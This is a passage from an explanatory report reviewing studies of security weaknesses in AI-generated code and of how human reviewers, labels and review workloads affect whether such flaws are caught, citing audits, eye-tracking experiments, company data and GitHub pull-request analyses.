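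The researchers scanned all versions with the static analyser Semgrep. In Python, it reported a weakness in 5.6% of the human functions and in 5.7% to 8.0% of each model's functions. The gap was wider in Java, at 3.0% for humans and 6.1% to 19.6% for the models. In C, the rate was 8.9% for humans and 6.7% to 9.4% for the models, and the human functions had more of the findings that Semgrep rates as most serious.

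The type of weakness matters more for review than the total. Every author had the same number of functions in each language, so the counts are comparable within a row:

| Weakness | Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Python | 1,152 | 1,294 | 1,305 | 1,179 |
| Weak cryptographic algorithm | Python | 1,097 | 1,626 | 1,668 | 1,148 |
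| Predictable random values | Python | 1,272 | 2,045 | 1,853 | 1,889 |
| Constant cryptographic key | Java | 541 | 989 | 1,757 | 367 |
| Command injection | Python | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Sensitive data in log files | Java | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Unusual conditions not checked | Python | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Buffer overflow | C | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |

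SQL injection is about equally common in human and model Python code, while weak cryptographic algorithms are up to 1.5 times as common in the models' code. Command injection, the flaw in the `setDate` puzzle, produced three to six times as many findings in model code as in human code. DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions wrote sensitive data to log files eight times as often as the human ones, and uninstructed reviewers in the MD5 experiment almost never reported that kind of flaw.

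The researchers inspected a random selection of Semgrep's reports but didn't estimate how many were false alarms. Semgrep searches for patterns in the text, so it finds an insecure call more easily than a missing protection. It also couldn't properly analyse the 16% of Qwen's C functions that were empty or malformed, which probably makes that model look safer than it is.

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 functions. Its code resembled the human code more closely than the older models' did, for example in the length of its Python and Java functions, which were nearly as long as the human ones. Semgrep reported a weakness in 30.2% of its functions and 22.7% of the human versions. The difference was clearest in Python (28.0% against 15.5%) and was not statistically significant in Java. Opus 4.8 again produced more command injection than the human authors, with 26 findings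 in Python against 8.

Both rates are high because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced several findings. This may also exaggerate the gap, since a newer model could share the older models' weaknesses, whereas the researchers did not choose tasks based on human errors. The test shows that a model from 2026 still makes some of the older models' errors, but not how often it makes them on ordinary tasks.

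### The same misuse in different languages

Researchers have tested reviewers and puzzle solvers mostly in Java and Python, but models write code in dozens of languages. Findings in one language would be more useful if models handled a given misuse similarly in every language.

Some evidence of this comes from the models' internals. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) created 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The programs in each pair differed only in one cryptographic decision, such as using CBC mode instead of ECB or a random key instead of a constant one. The pairs covered ten types of misuse.

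The researchers fed both programs to each of five small open models released in 2024 and recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers that it computes while processing text. They subtracted the numbers for the insecure program from those for the secure one to get a direction, which represents the effect of the correction inside the model. They compared directions using a score on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

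The average similarity score was 0.61 to 0.69 for the same misuse in different languages, depending on the model, and 0.10 to 0.13 for different misuses in the same language. For every model, the researchers could also identify a misuse in at least 38 of 40 cases by comparing its direction in one language with the directions from the other three. They used these similarities to develop CrypSteer, a method for making generated code more secure.

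These models therefore seem to represent a misuse such as ECB mode in largely the same way across programming languages. A simpler explanation for some of the similarity may be that the programs share names, since changing SHA-1 to SHA-256 looks almost the same in Java and Python. The measurements also concern how models process code they are given, so they don't show that a model makes the same mistakes equally often in every language. The larger models that developers use today may also differ.

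If the pattern holds for larger models, a reviewer who moves from Java to C# will see the same kinds of mistakes in a new syntax. Knowing why ECB is weak would still help, but the reviewer would have to learn which of each library's defaults are insecure.

### What each type of error asks of a reviewer

The audits sort errors by their technical cause, which doesn't indicate how hard they are to catch in review. For that purpose, it is more useful to sort them by what a reviewer can see:

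| Error | Example | Where it shows | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | A call that the Rust compiler rejects | When someone compiles or runs the program | Usually nothing |
| Weak choice written out | MD5, a constant key | In the line itself | Recognise it as weak |
| Insecure default | `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` | In the documentation | Know or look up what the call leaves out |
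| Missing protection | No check that data fits into memory | Nowhere in the change | Think of what should be there |
| Vulnerable package | A package needed to build `bcrypt` | In a database of known flaws | Check what the program installs |

This sorting is an inference from the audits. None of the studies described here gave reviewers model-generated code containing each type of error and compared how often they caught each type. The types also overlap. For example, the Java socket that doesn't check the server's name has an insecure default and lacks a protection.

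The closest evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which reviewers noticed an SQL injection far more often than a missing check on vacation days. This may be because missing protections are harder to spot than suspicious lines, but it may also be because SQL injection is well known.

Calls to functions that don't exist are the error most specific to models, but they probably matter least for security review. In Java or Rust, a program with such a call doesn't compile, and an agent that can run the compiler will usually correct the call before anyone reviews it. In Python, the program fails only when it reaches the call, so a call in rarely used code could survive testing. It would then usually cause a crash, which seldom lets an attacker in.

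Model-generated code is most like human-written code in its weak choices and insecure defaults. Models produce the same constant keys, outdated algorithms and insecure encryption modes that researchers have counted in human software for more than a decade. A reviewer's knowledge that MD5 is unsuitable for passwords doesn't depend on who wrote the code. The detection rates from the review experiments should therefore be a reasonable guide to how often reviewers catch these errors in model-generated code, as long as they read it as carefully as a colleague's.

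The experiments are a weaker guide to missing protections, because most of the flaws researchers planted were visible in a particular line. It is also uncertain whether models omit protections more often than people do. DeepSeek-Coder's C functions often ignored error codes returned by other functions, and did so more than any other author's in the comparison. But in Python, human authors failed to check for unusual conditions far more often than any of the models did. The security headers missing from Andročec's applications can't be compared with human work, because nobody built the same applications by hand.

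Reviewers of model-generated code may also see the same mistake repeatedly. In the Java audit, Llama misused an API in every valid program it wrote for six tasks, across repeated requests. In the Python comparison, code from GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder had more findings than human-written code but no greater variety of weaknesses. A reviewer who learns a model's habits could catch many flaws with a short checklist. A reviewer who doesn't know that a particular call is insecure would approve it every time, whereas a team of human developers would probably write some of those calls correctly. The review experiments couldn't detect either effect, because each participant reviewed only one or two pieces of code.

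## Experiments on how people judge code they believe a model wrote

It is still unclear whether reviewers read a model's code as carefully as a colleague's. The most direct test would give professional reviewers code that a model actually wrote, including the vulnerabilities it introduced, and count how many they report, but no published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have instead put authorship labels on human-written code, compared programs written with and without an assistant, and watched developers check code they had just requested from a model.

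### The closest thing to a direct test

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) observed 14 professional developers with one to five years of experience as they worked with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose among adding a profile-update feature to a web service, setting up a new project, and repairing an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The task descriptions contained no security requirements, although the researchers had interviewed all participants about security just beforehand.

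Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task description had not mentioned. One read the code for the profile feature and saw that it took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned of the risk of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server with requests. This participant admitted not having thought of them.

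Two successes out of 14 is 14%, with an interval from about 4% to 40%. This rate isn't comparable to detection rates for planted vulnerabilities, because participants chose different tasks and Gemini wrote new code for each, so they did not all face the same flaws. They also had little at stake. One was satisfied with the result in the study but said it would not have satisfied him at work. Bappy and colleagues report that experience did not reliably predict success, but two successes are far too few to reveal a pattern.

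These developers were also not independent reviewers, because they had written the prompt and wanted to finish the task. A colleague who receives the pull request only has to judge it, so they may be more critical, but they also know less about what the code is supposed to do.

### Two reasons why a reviewer might defer to a model

Many people worry that reviewers will review a model's code less strictly than a colleague's. This could happen in two ways, and each requires different evidence.

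Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little independent checking. In code review, it depends on what reviewers believe about the source of the code. A reviewer who thinks a capable model wrote a function may check it less, even if the function is badly written.

Models tend to write fluent code, with consistent names, a neat layout and helpful comments. Reviewers may take this fluency as a sign that the code is correct, which could mislead them even if they don't know that a model wrote it.

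In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that both contribute. Human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, such as misreading a specification or losing track of a complicated plan, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. A model builds its code from probable continuations of the text so far, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. Spinellis expects automation bias to make the problem worse. The argument is plausible, but Spinellis gives no data on code review to support it.

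Spinellis's evidence for automation bias comes from other fields, where people who received automated recommendations accepted wrong ones and overlooked problems the system had not flagged. Those systems helped people judge something else, such as a patient or an aircraft's instruments, whereas code reviewers judge the model's output itself. Review comments written by a model are a closer parallel. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which such comments redirected expert developers' attention. With the comments, the developers found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones.

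*Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, cites evidence that users overestimate the reliability of model-generated code, but also evidence that developers reject correct code because it is complex or poorly explained.

There is less evidence on fluency. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, showed programmers a model's JavaScript solutions with or without model-written comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments significantly influenced how much of the code programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. But being influenced by comments isn't necessarily a mistake, since comments also help people understand code, and the experiment didn't measure how many flaws the programmers missed.

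Fluency may also matter less for insecure API calls than for other errors, because calls such as `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` look short and conventional whether a human or a model writes them. The hidden risks in the Java puzzles barely lowered participants' confidence, even though no model had polished that code.

Researchers could test the two explanations separately. Putting different labels on identical code tests the effect of believing that a model wrote it. They could test the effect of fluency by keeping the label and the flaw the same and varying how tidy the code is. Several groups have done the first kind of experiment, but the second is missing from the research on security review.

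### Identical code with and without a label

The most detailed recent experiment of this kind is by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files, each presented as a pull request. Participants had worked in the software industry for seven years on average, and most were developers. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each.

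Humans wrote all the code, which the researchers took from two popular open-source projects and shortened. They used versions from before October 2021 so that no coding assistant could have contributed. They chose seven segments, from 2 to 25 lines long, to carry a provenance label, a mark indicating that a model wrote the code. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files, and the researchers varied which two. The same segment was labeled for some participants and unlabeled for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

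The eye tracker measured fixation time and saccade length. A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and the total fixation time on a segment indicates how long someone spent processing it. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. Short saccades suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked longer at labelled code. The estimate from the statistical model corresponds to roughly 39% more fixation time on average, with an interval from about 9% to 75%. The extra time was concentrated in code that took a while to read:

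- On very short segments, the label made no meaningful difference.
- On a six-line segment with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to an average of 15.
- On a 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

The estimated effect on saccade length was close to zero, with an interval from about 7% shorter to 11% longer. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly, even though many said they had.

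That conclusion depends on treating saccade length as a measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a segment twice at the same pace doubles the fixation time without changing the typical saccade length, and most people would call that more thorough. The reviewers did not skim the code that supposedly came from a model, which makes one version of automation bias unlikely among them.

It is less clear that the belief about the author caused the extra attention. The label highlighted the segment and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Of the 14 participants who reported using this prompt, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven used it as documentation, and two did both. Comparing code with a prompt takes time whoever wrote the code, so a label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

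### What reviewers looked for in labelled code

In interviews after the review, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted models more expected few logic errors and looked for quality problems, such as poor readability or a style that didn't match the rest of the project, while those who trusted them less focused on whether the logic was right.

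One test manager trusted model-generated code more than human code and expected its main weakness to be quality. The manager still spent more time on the labelled files than on the unlabelled ones.

Neither change of criteria seems likely to help reviewers catch an insecure API call. Using ECB mode, for example, is not untidy or a logic error in the usual sense, so a reviewer could check a labelled segment carefully for both problems and still approve it.

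Some reviewers were more suspicious of strange code if they thought a model had written it. A game developer explained that if a human had written something oddly complex, there was probably a reason for it, whereas the same oddity in a model's function immediately stood out. Such suspicion would help reviewers catch problems in unusual code, but most insecure calls look ordinary.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, one of which also contained a security weakness. They had told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not count how many of these problems participants found. The experiment therefore does not show whether detection was better, equal or worse in labelled code.

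Looking at code for longer may help reviewers. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues (2017) in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. But the MD5 experiment suggested that extra time is little help to a reviewer who doesn't know that an algorithm is weak.

### Labels and where reviewers look

In 2020, before today's coding assistants existed, Bertram and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten people as they read software patches labelled as written by a human or a machine. As in Khojah and colleagues' newer study, the label did not change the length of saccades. But according to Khojah and colleagues' summary, participants shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated, which raises a concern that the newer study's design couldn't address.

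Khojah and colleagues had deliberately left out tests, so their participants could not shift their attention from the code to the tests. Real pull requests usually include tests, and most insecure calls pass them. If a provenance label leads reviewers to check the tests more closely and the code less, they could be more careful overall and still miss more API misuse. Ten people are too few to establish that reviewers generally do this, and the label referred to automated repair tools, which were much less capable than current models.

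Labels had a more encouraging effect in an experiment by Tang and colleagues (2024), in which 28 participants checked and repaired code that GitHub Copilot had actually generated. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the participants as students. Only some were told where the code came from. They searched and checked more and repaired the code better than the others, but their mental workload was also higher. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that participants could not reliably recognise model-generated code on their own.

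Unlike the two other eye-tracking studies, this one measured how well people dealt with errors, and they did better when told that a model wrote the code. But someone told to repair a program expects to find something wrong, which a reviewer deciding whether to approve it may not. The participants were also looking for ordinary errors rather than vulnerabilities.

The benefit of labels may shrink as they become common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the extra effort may be acceptable when only occasional changes are labeled as generated. In a company where models write most of the code, nearly every change would carry the label, and reviewers could hardly give all of them extra scrutiny.

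### Labels and what reviewers accept

The largest experiment to score reviewers' decisions found no effect from labeling a code revision as written by a human or an AI. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change and accept or reject the proposed code revision it included. The researchers also varied whether the revision was correct and whether the code was simple or complex.

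Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported difference in how often people accepted incorrect revisions based on whether they believed an AI had proposed them. This suggests that automation bias was not strong, but it doesn't exclude a small effect, and the errors were not specifically vulnerabilities. Acceptance rates are still a more direct measure of deference than eye movements, because accepting an incorrect change is the mistake people worry about.

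Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, whichever author the label named. Under a simple version of the fluency explanation, people would instead accept too much when code is easy to read. More likely, people are more willing to accept a revision when they find it hard to evaluate. Reviewers may therefore defer to a long and intricate change from a model, but they would probably do the same for one from a human.

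Other experiments asked people to rate the code or its author. Their results differ in a way that may depend on how familiar the reviewers were with AI:

- Huang and colleagues (2020) found that students accepted patches labelled as machine-written less often than those labelled as human-written. Rahman and colleagues describe the difference as small.
- Gai and colleagues (2025) found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated authors who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.
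- Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, found no penalty at all among 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code.

The Microsoft experiment is the most relevant of the three to security review because engineers rated the code's security. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said AI had helped generate the code or no AI was involved, and whether it presented the author as a junior or a very senior engineer. The statement about AI did not detectably change the security rating, any other rating, or the number of comments.

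Engineers rated the same code as slightly less secure when it supposedly came from a junior colleague, but the information about AI had no such effect. Butler and colleagues' description still named a human as the author, with AI as a tool, so engineers might react differently to a change that an agent had submitted by itself.

The lack of an effect may also be due to participants not noticing the information about AI, which was one sentence in the description. The researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. Some clearly had, because optional written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases when the description said that AI had helped, compared with 7 of 236 when it said that no AI was involved. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues did not report how many the engineers found, so the equal ratings don't establish that engineers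 found bugs equally often under both descriptions.

When a label had an effect in these experiments, it mostly made people slower, more thorough or more critical. This is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. Practitioners describe themselves in the same way. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 of them matching questions about pull requests written by humans and by AI:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
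|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% also reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. Respondents said they were less likely to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence, which would be good for security if they acted on it. But the survey's respondents compared the two situations directly, so they may have described how they think they should react. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccades showed no sign of it.

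The label experiments also don't show how people review model-written code when it isn't labeled. If a label makes reviewers more careful, that benefit disappears when an author doesn't mention using a model. Tang and colleagues' participants often couldn't tell whether a model had written the code, so many reviewers probably wouldn't notice. They would then give the code the same attention as a colleague's, and any effect of its fluency on their judgment would remain.

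### Earlier experiments on writing code with an assistant

Before there was much research on reviewers of model-generated code, the main question was whether people write less secure programs when they use an assistant. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, recalls that audits of the models could not answer this question, because people can correct, reject or worsen a model's suggestions before they deliver the code.

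Two well-known experiments from 2023, by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues, came to different conclusions. Asare and colleagues later added a third result:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Security with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | Short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, including encryption and a database query | Worse |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 | A shopping list program in C | Critical bugs at most 10% more frequent |
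| Asare and colleagues | 25 | Two problems of different difficulty | Better on the harder problem, no difference on the easier one |

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which studies how developers repair vulnerabilities with a model's help, calls the results of such experiments mixed but concerning. The results probably differ partly because the tasks did. Perry and colleagues chose tasks that require a decision about security, such as how to encrypt a message, and a program can still work when an assistant makes that decision badly. The differences in their experiment were clearest for encryption and the database query, the tasks most similar to the API misuse in this report's other evidence.

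The shopping list task in the experiment by Sandoval and colleagues involved a different kind of risk, memory errors in C. Programmers have to manage memory themselves in C, and they make many mistakes with it even without an assistant, so a model that makes similar mistakes at a similar rate won't change the total much. The experiment is therefore reassuring about memory errors in a small C program, but it provides little evidence about whether people accept a weak encryption mode.

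The studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues judged whether each answer was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues related the number of bugs to the amount of code. Suppose someone writes 100 lines with one critical bug without help, and 200 lines with two critical bugs with an assistant. The number of bugs per line is the same, but an attacker has twice as many bugs to exploit. A measure based on whole answers would detect a difference that a rate per line would miss.

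All three samples were small, and the two experiments from 2023 used early assistants based on OpenAI's Codex models. Current models write secure code more often, especially when the prompt mentions security, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. The work by Bappy and colleagues suggests that developers using newer tools still seldom mention security unless the task does. The paper gives inconsistent counts, reporting in one place that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt and in another that 12 did not.

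None of these experiments measured how well people detect flaws. A participant's program may have been secure because the assistant suggested a secure call that the participant never examined, and a flaw may have come from the participant's own changes. To find out how often users catch insecure suggestions, researchers would have to record each one and what the user did with it.

The results are more informative about the people who submit code for review. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities, perhaps because they also knew more about security. An author who wrongly believes the code is secure has no reason to point out the risky line or ask for a security specialist,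 so the reviewer has to notice the problem without help.

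## What happens to model-generated code in real code review

Every participant in an experiment gets code and time to read it, but a reviewer at work may have a dozen other pull requests waiting and approve a change after a glance. The team may also merge it with no human review. Studies of companies and public repositories give some idea of how often code gets little or no human review, but much less information about which flaws got through.

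### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a single mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

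The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI tools:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
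| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, about 11 had no human review. It now had about 310, and roughly 99 of them had none, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but more slowly than the total.

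The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. This suggests that most of the extra work was reviewed less closely, though a reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. Careful review did not get faster. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026.

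Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-authored code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. This fits the eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked longer at code labelled as a model's, although some of the extra time may have been spent waiting rather than reading. The fall in human review therefore seems to be due more to volume than to trust in the model.

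### Why few reverts say little about security

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers were also not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such short-term measures miss defects and incidents.

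Whether code gets reverted is an especially poor measure of security errors, because developers revert what they notice. A call like `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` causes no visible problem, so nobody has a reason to undo the change. Such errors can last for years. Egele and colleagues followed a password manager for two years, and every version they described had a misuse.

The study also ended too early for most of these errors to surface. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, which means much of this code was less than six months old when the data ended. Someone who later finds an insecure call will probably correct that one line instead of reverting the whole change, since other code may depend on the change by then. That correction would count as neither a revert nor a fix within two weeks.

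### Who reviews agents' pull requests on GitHub

Much of the research on public projects uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 900,000 pull requests by coding agents. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from popular projects, meaning those with at least 100 GitHub stars. These pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so the agents that wrote them are now well out of date.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted this subset of pull requests by who had left review comments. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

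A few unusual projects account for much of this. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single repository supplied 8,913 of the pull requests, more than a quarter, and 22 repositories supplied half. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, the difference between agents and humans almost disappeared, with a person visibly taking part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

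About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Excluding these and similar messages to automated systems, there were 0.43 human comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, including remarks like "thanks". Fewer ordinary comments does not necessarily mean less reading, since reviewers who tell an agent to fix something may have read the code closely.

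Duma and colleagues could not see when a reviewer approved a pull request without commenting, which happened with about half of all pull requests at the company above. Studies that define human review differently get very different results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classes 89% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev as human-reviewed. It covers more popular projects, with at least 500 stars, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 16% and 89%.

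*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a stricter and clearer measure, a formal review by someone other than the pull request's author. In the public repositories of 224 organisations working on AI, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had such a review. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active contributors probably caused it.

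Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the agents' merged pull requests in their sample of public projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. This is the opposite of the trend at the company, perhaps because many public projects were still experimenting with agents in 2025.

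Much of this review was not independent, however. The developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with a comparable figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For security, "author" seems more accurate, because this developer is in the same position as those Bappy and colleagues observed, who rarely caught security problems that the task had not mentioned.

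Contributors with little ownership of the code may be the least likely to have their work reviewed, although they need it most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved such pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from these contributors than when they came from core members.

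### What acceptance and rejection reveal

Watanabe and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests created with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects with human-written ones. According to Siddiq and colleagues' summary of the results, projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The share merged without revision was similar, at 54.9% and 58.5%.

The extra rejections don't show that reviewers caught more flaws. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies of why agents' pull requests fail. One examined rejections by hand and found that most came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, or failing builds or tests. In the other, most rejected pull requests closed without a comment on any line of code.

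Security changes seem to get more attention. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 agent pull requests in AIDev whose main purpose was security, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding an access check. These drew an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0 for the agents' other pull requests, and the median time to a decision was 3.9 hours, compared with about 7 minutes. Projects merged 61.5% of the security pull requests and 77.3% of the others.

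Size explains most of the difference in merge rates between security-related pull requests and others. Siddiq and colleagues measured size by the length of the description and found no significant gap among short and medium pull requests. Among the longest, projects merged 53.4% of the security-related ones and 60.2% of the others. In the same repositories, projects merged a higher share of security-related pull requests by humans (79.2%), but the comparison did not match human and agent changes for difficulty.

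These pull requests are also explicitly about security, which may affect reviewers much like the security instruction in the experiments. The sample would not include a pull request that adds an invoice export containing an insecure AES call, and its reviewer would have no such cue to think about security.

Even with the prompt, reviewers' decisions had little to do with whether a scanner found a new flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) selected 675 security-related agent pull requests from AIDev by a different method and ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project's code before and after the change. In 104 cases (15%), a change meant to improve security added at least one new finding.

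If reviewers had been filtering out flagged changes, these should be more common among rejected pull requests than merged ones. Adding up the published results by outcome gives 51 flagged out of 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 out of 219 rejected ones (13%). The odds ratio for merging a flagged change versus an unflagged one is about 1.1, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.8. This is consistent with a modest filtering effect but not a strong one.

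Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the findings, and over a third concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which a reasonable reviewer might let pass. Many of these pull requests may also have had no human reader. The result therefore reflects the whole process, including the decision not to review, more than what reviewers notice when they read the code. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports a similar result for agents' pull requests that drew no discussion. Of these, 98.5% left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged, and their effect on security did not influence whether projects accepted them.

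### Flaws in published code

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public code on GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, then dropped 586 where the phrase was not in a comment. The static analyser CodeQL reported at least one recognised type of weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%). Files attributed to ChatGPT made up over 90% of those collected, and their rate was 16% in Python, 9% in JavaScript and 2.5% in TypeScript.

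The 12.1% figure is well below the misuse rates in laboratory audits, but those audits chose tasks that require a security decision, and an ordinary file may not require one. Schreiber and Tippe also attributed everything after the comment to the tool, but the first flaw typically appeared 43 lines later, and a person might have written that code. Most importantly, they did not record whether anyone had reviewed the files, so the 12.1% figure cannot show how often reviewers missed flaws.

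Public vulnerability records come closer to showing confirmed harm. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from a published vulnerability, finds the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed it, and traces the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then searches that earlier commit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line, and uses a language model to check that the commit caused the vulnerability. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools in 46,831 security advisories. According to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

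Dividing 78 by 46,831 would be misleading, because only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace and many AI tools leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao cites OpenClaw, a project that has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely model-written. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them because most traces of AI use were gone.

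One of the 78 is in code that the coding agent Devin contributed to wolfSSL, an encryption library. An attacker with physical access to certain small processors could disturb a calculation and compromise the keys. The flaw is in the library itself rather than in how another program uses it, and spotting it in review would take rare expertise.

The Radar does not record whether a person approved the code. No public tracker appears to link a vulnerability to both model-generated code and the reviewer who approved that code, so there is no list of cases in which human review is known to have failed. Compiling one should be possible for open-source projects, because the commit that introduced the flaw often belongs to a pull request with a visible history.

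### What reviewers say about the workload

The evidence on fatigue and responsibility comes from what people report, not from measurements. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 public documents about code review and analysed a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, made up of 1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles. They used language models to label the passages, then built a theory of cause and effect from the labels.

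The researchers describe a common complaint that agents produce code faster than people can review it. Some practitioners worry about burnout, because the job is shifting from writing code, which many enjoy, to reviewing it, which many don't. In open source, people also complain that a contributor can generate a poor change in minutes and leave a maintainer to sort it out. Others think human review is becoming unnecessary. The researchers conclude that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work.

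None of this establishes how common fatigue is. People who post about code review tend to be early adopters or people with a grievance, some of the articles promote a product, and language models may have written part of the corpus. The complaint about volume is still believable because it matches what He and colleagues measured, but there is no comparable measurement of burnout.

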